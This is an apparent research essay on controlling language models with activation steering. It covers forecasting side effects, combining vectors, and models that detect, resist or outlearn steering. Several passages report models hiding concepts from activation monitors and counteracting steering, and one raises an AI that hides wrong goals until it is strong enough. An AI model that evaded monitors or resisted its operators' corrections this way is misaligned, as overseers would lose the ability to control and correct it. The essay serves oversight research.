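Ong and colleagues also tried to forecast side effects before steering a model. From ordinary, unsteered replies, they learned a matrix W that predicts how activations at the steering layer carry over to a later layer. They also trained a probe r for each behaviour at that later layer. The forecast effect of a steering vector v on a behaviour is then

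r · (W·v)

For steering vectors the method had not seen, its forecasts of side effects had a rank correlation of 0.35 to 0.39 with the measured effects. Comparing the directions of the vectors gave a correlation of 0.14 to 0.28. Among the largest forecast effects, the method correctly predicted whether the behaviour would increase or decrease in 68 to 78 percent of cases.

Existing measurements were more useful than the forecast. Copying the known side effects of the most similar vector gave a correlation of 0.47 to 0.52, and two measurements of the same vector's effects, each on a separate half of the prompts, agreed at 0.83 to 0.91. An operator who is able to test a vector should therefore do so. The forecast can help the operator decide what to test first, and it took far less data than measuring every effect, for which Ong and colleagues needed roughly 128,000 steered replies per model.

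### Why several vectors are hard to combine

An operator may want a model to be more thorough and more open about its uncertainty. In Gemma-3-4B, Ong and colleagues found that steering towards thoroughness increased disclosure of uncertainty, but steering towards disclosure reduced thoroughness. Among pairs of behaviours that significantly affected each other, 18 to 26 percent had effects in opposite directions like these. The similarity between two steering vectors cannot predict this difference, because it is the same whichever behaviour is steered.

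Suppose each side effect is half as large as the main effect. If t and u are the strengths of the two vectors, the changes in behaviour are

thoroughness: t − 0.5·u

disclosure: 0.5·t + u

An operator who has tested each vector separately and wants both behaviours to rise by 1 would set both strengths to 1, which would raise thoroughness by only 0.5 and disclosure by 1.5. The strengths that would raise both by 1 are t = 1.2 and u = 0.4, and the operator can calculate them from the side effects without knowing what either vector represents.

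Two feedback controllers, taking turns to adjust one strength each to correct one behaviour each, would also converge on these values, because each round leaves a quarter of the previous error. If the side effects were 1.2 times the main effects, however, each round would multiply the error by 1.44, and the pair would be unstable even though either controller would work perfectly alone.

This calculation assumes that the effects of the vectors add up. Hewitt's example of two vectors whose sum steers for a third task shows that they may not. If they don't, an operator would have to test the combinations directly, and ten vectors have 1,013 combinations of two or more, even with each vector's strength fixed.

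### Models that detect steering or recover from it

A steering method that works on one model may not work on another. In *Steering off Course* (2025), Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues tested three steering methods on up to 36 models from 14 families. Many models showed no improvement, and some got worse. An operator who changes models therefore has to retest the method as well as compute new vectors.

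Some models can also recover while they are still being steered. McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, asked models to explain ordinary subjects while steering them towards something irrelevant. In one case, Llama-3.3-70B answered a question about probability by discussing standing, sitting and lying down. It then wrote that it had made a mistake and gave a mostly correct explanation, even though the steering continued.

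Llama-3.3-70B restarted and improved its answer in this way in 3.8 percent of steered replies. Four smaller models did so in less than 1 percent. No model restarted in 7,892 replies without steering. When the prompt told Llama-3.3-70B to get back on track if it noticed itself going off topic, the rate rose to 14.8 percent. These figures include only recoveries stated explicitly in the reply.

The restart seems to be mostly a reaction to the text. An unsteered model given the beginning of an off-topic answer corrected itself more often than the steered model did. Staying on topic afterwards is harder to explain, because the preceding on-topic text accounted for only about half of the improvement. The researchers also identified 26 sparse autoencoder features associated with self-correction. Setting these features to zero reduced successful recoveries from 3.8 to 2.8 percent, while removing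 random features did not reduce recoveries. This is some evidence that knowledge of a model's internals can help an operator limit recoveries, though most still occurred.

Studies disagree on whether models can detect that they are being steered. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) reports that open-weight models detect added vectors at moderate rates without false alarms. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) finds no evidence that models' reports track such interventions. In small models, apparent detection may reflect a general shift toward answering "yes". *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) found that steering a small model made "yes" answers more likely by the same amount for a question about injected thoughts and a control question.

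Models can be trained to detect steering reliably. In *Steering Awareness*, Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025) fine-tuned seven models to report added vectors and name their concepts. The best detected 95.5 percent of vectors for new concepts and raised no false alarms. But detecting the steering did not help these models resist it. In five of them, steering towards a wrong answer succeeded 4 to 25 percentage points more often than before the training. One reason is that strong steering had often made the original models incoherent, while the trained models stayed fluent and gave the wrong answer.

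Models can also change their own activations on request. Kowalski, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Activation Control in Large Language Models*, asked 25 models to copy a sentence while thinking about a concept such as bread, or while not thinking about it. They measured how far the activations moved along that concept's direction. Their overall score, from 0 to 1, combines six abilities, including strengthening a concept by degrees and confining it to part of the sentence. Scores ranged from 0.059 to 0.538 and did not rise with model size. Llama 3.1 8B scored highest, above models with hundreds of billions of parameters.

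No model could confine the change to a chosen layer, but in simple tasks this control was enough to hide a concept from several kinds of activation monitor. The experiment shows that many of the models have some of the abilities they would need to counteract steering, but they were following instructions, so whether they would do it of their own accord remains untested here.

### What compensation does to a guarantee

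The proofs for simple feedback controllers assume that the controlled system responds to each input in a fixed way. For the growing variable in earlier sections, the rule u = −1.2·x brings x to zero in one step. Now suppose the system also cancels a share c of each input one step later:

x(t+1) = 1.2·x(t) + u(t) − c·u(t−1)

Under the same rule, this becomes

x(t+1) = 1.2·c·x(t−1)

If the system cancels half of each input, x still shrinks to 60 percent of its size every two steps. If it cancels 90 percent, x grows by 8 percent every two steps. The original proof was correct, but it applied to a system that did not compensate.

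The operator can recover a guarantee by showing that c always stays below about 0.83. The operator need not know how the compensation works, because a bound on what the equations leave out is enough, as it was for the fast behaviour that adaptive controllers ignored. Nobody has established such a bound for a language model. McKenzie and colleagues' results suggest that it would have to cover many conditions, since recovery varied with the strength of steering and adding one sentence nearly quadrupled the recovery.

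### Models that keep learning

A model that learns while in use may change after any test of it. *Maintaining Alignment during RSI as a Feedback Control Problem*, an essay about recursive self-improvement (AI systems repeatedly improving themselves), argues that such a system needs continual correction. The essay compares relying on a perfect initial setting to launching a rocket at exactly the right angle and hoping it hits Mars. Real spacecraft correct their course on the way, so small launch errors don't matter much.

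The argument is sound for small, random changes. Like the disturbances to the growing variable, these changes can build up under a fixed setting, but regular correction keeps the error small.

According to the essay, this works only if developers start with a reasonably well-aligned model, have tests that cover most ways it could go wrong, know at least in which direction each correction changes the behaviour, and act quickly. Delay alone can make a controller unstable. For example, removing 80 percent of the measured error at each update works if the measurement is current, but if it is two updates old, the corrections overshoot by more each time. Pausing the AI after each round of improvement, as the essay suggests, would solve this problem if developers were willing and able to do it.

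Learning can also counteract steering. Suppose a behaviour equals b + 1, where b starts at 0 and can change with training, and the 1 comes from a fixed steering vector. If training rewards a value of 0 and removes a tenth of the error at each update, b moves towards −1. After 50 updates, only about half a percent of the steering effect remains. This can happen without the model detecting the vector. If an operator then removed the vector, the behaviour would be near −1, further from the operator's target of 1 than it was before steering.

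Continual correction does not fully solve this. Suppose the operator now raises the steering strength at each update by a tenth of the behaviour's shortfall from 1, while training pulls the behaviour towards 0 at the same rate. If b and the strength both start at zero, the behaviour settles at 0.5, but the strength keeps rising by 0.05 per update. It passes 10 after about 200 updates, by which time a real model might well be incoherent. The operator would have to change what the training rewards.

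One reader of the essay also objected that developers who could measure alignment reliably could simply train the model to score better on that measurement. Another said that pessimists expect the first capable AI to have the wrong goals already and to act on them only once it is strong enough, and that this worries them more than small errors growing. The second objection seems more serious, because every test before the AI acts might show an error of zero.

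Nobody appears to have tested the essay's argument directly. Fonseca Rivera and Africa's results support part of it, since modest fine-tuning changed how strongly models responded to steering. But they made new vectors for each version of a model, so their experiment doesn't show whether an old vector would have kept working. Kowalski and colleagues found that control over activations increased during the training of two Olmo models, from at most 0.23 early on to about 0.4 by the end. A bound on compensation measured early in training could therefore be too low later. There is no evidence yet on whether knowing a model's representations would help an operator keep up with such changes better than repeated testing would.

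### How much to rely on testing again

The evidence favours the behavioural view where an operator can sample the new prompts or measure the new side effects. Looking inside the network helped researchers choose their tests, but direct measurement gave better results. Steering that works under one set of conditions may still fail under another, because reversals and side effects were common. For models that compensate for steering or keep learning, the evidence doesn't yet favour either testing or identifying representations. Control theory suggests that the operator would need at least a bound on how far the model can counteract steering.

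A useful experiment would put several steered models through many rounds of further training, some neutral and some rewarding the opposite of the steered behaviour. One team would leave its steering vectors unchanged, a second would retune them using behavioural tests after each round, and a third would use the same amount of compute to track the relevant representations and update the vectors to match. Independent testers would then compare the models on new prompts and record side effects. If the third team kept behaviour within the agreed limits for longer than the second, that would be a practical reason to identify representations in models that keep changing.
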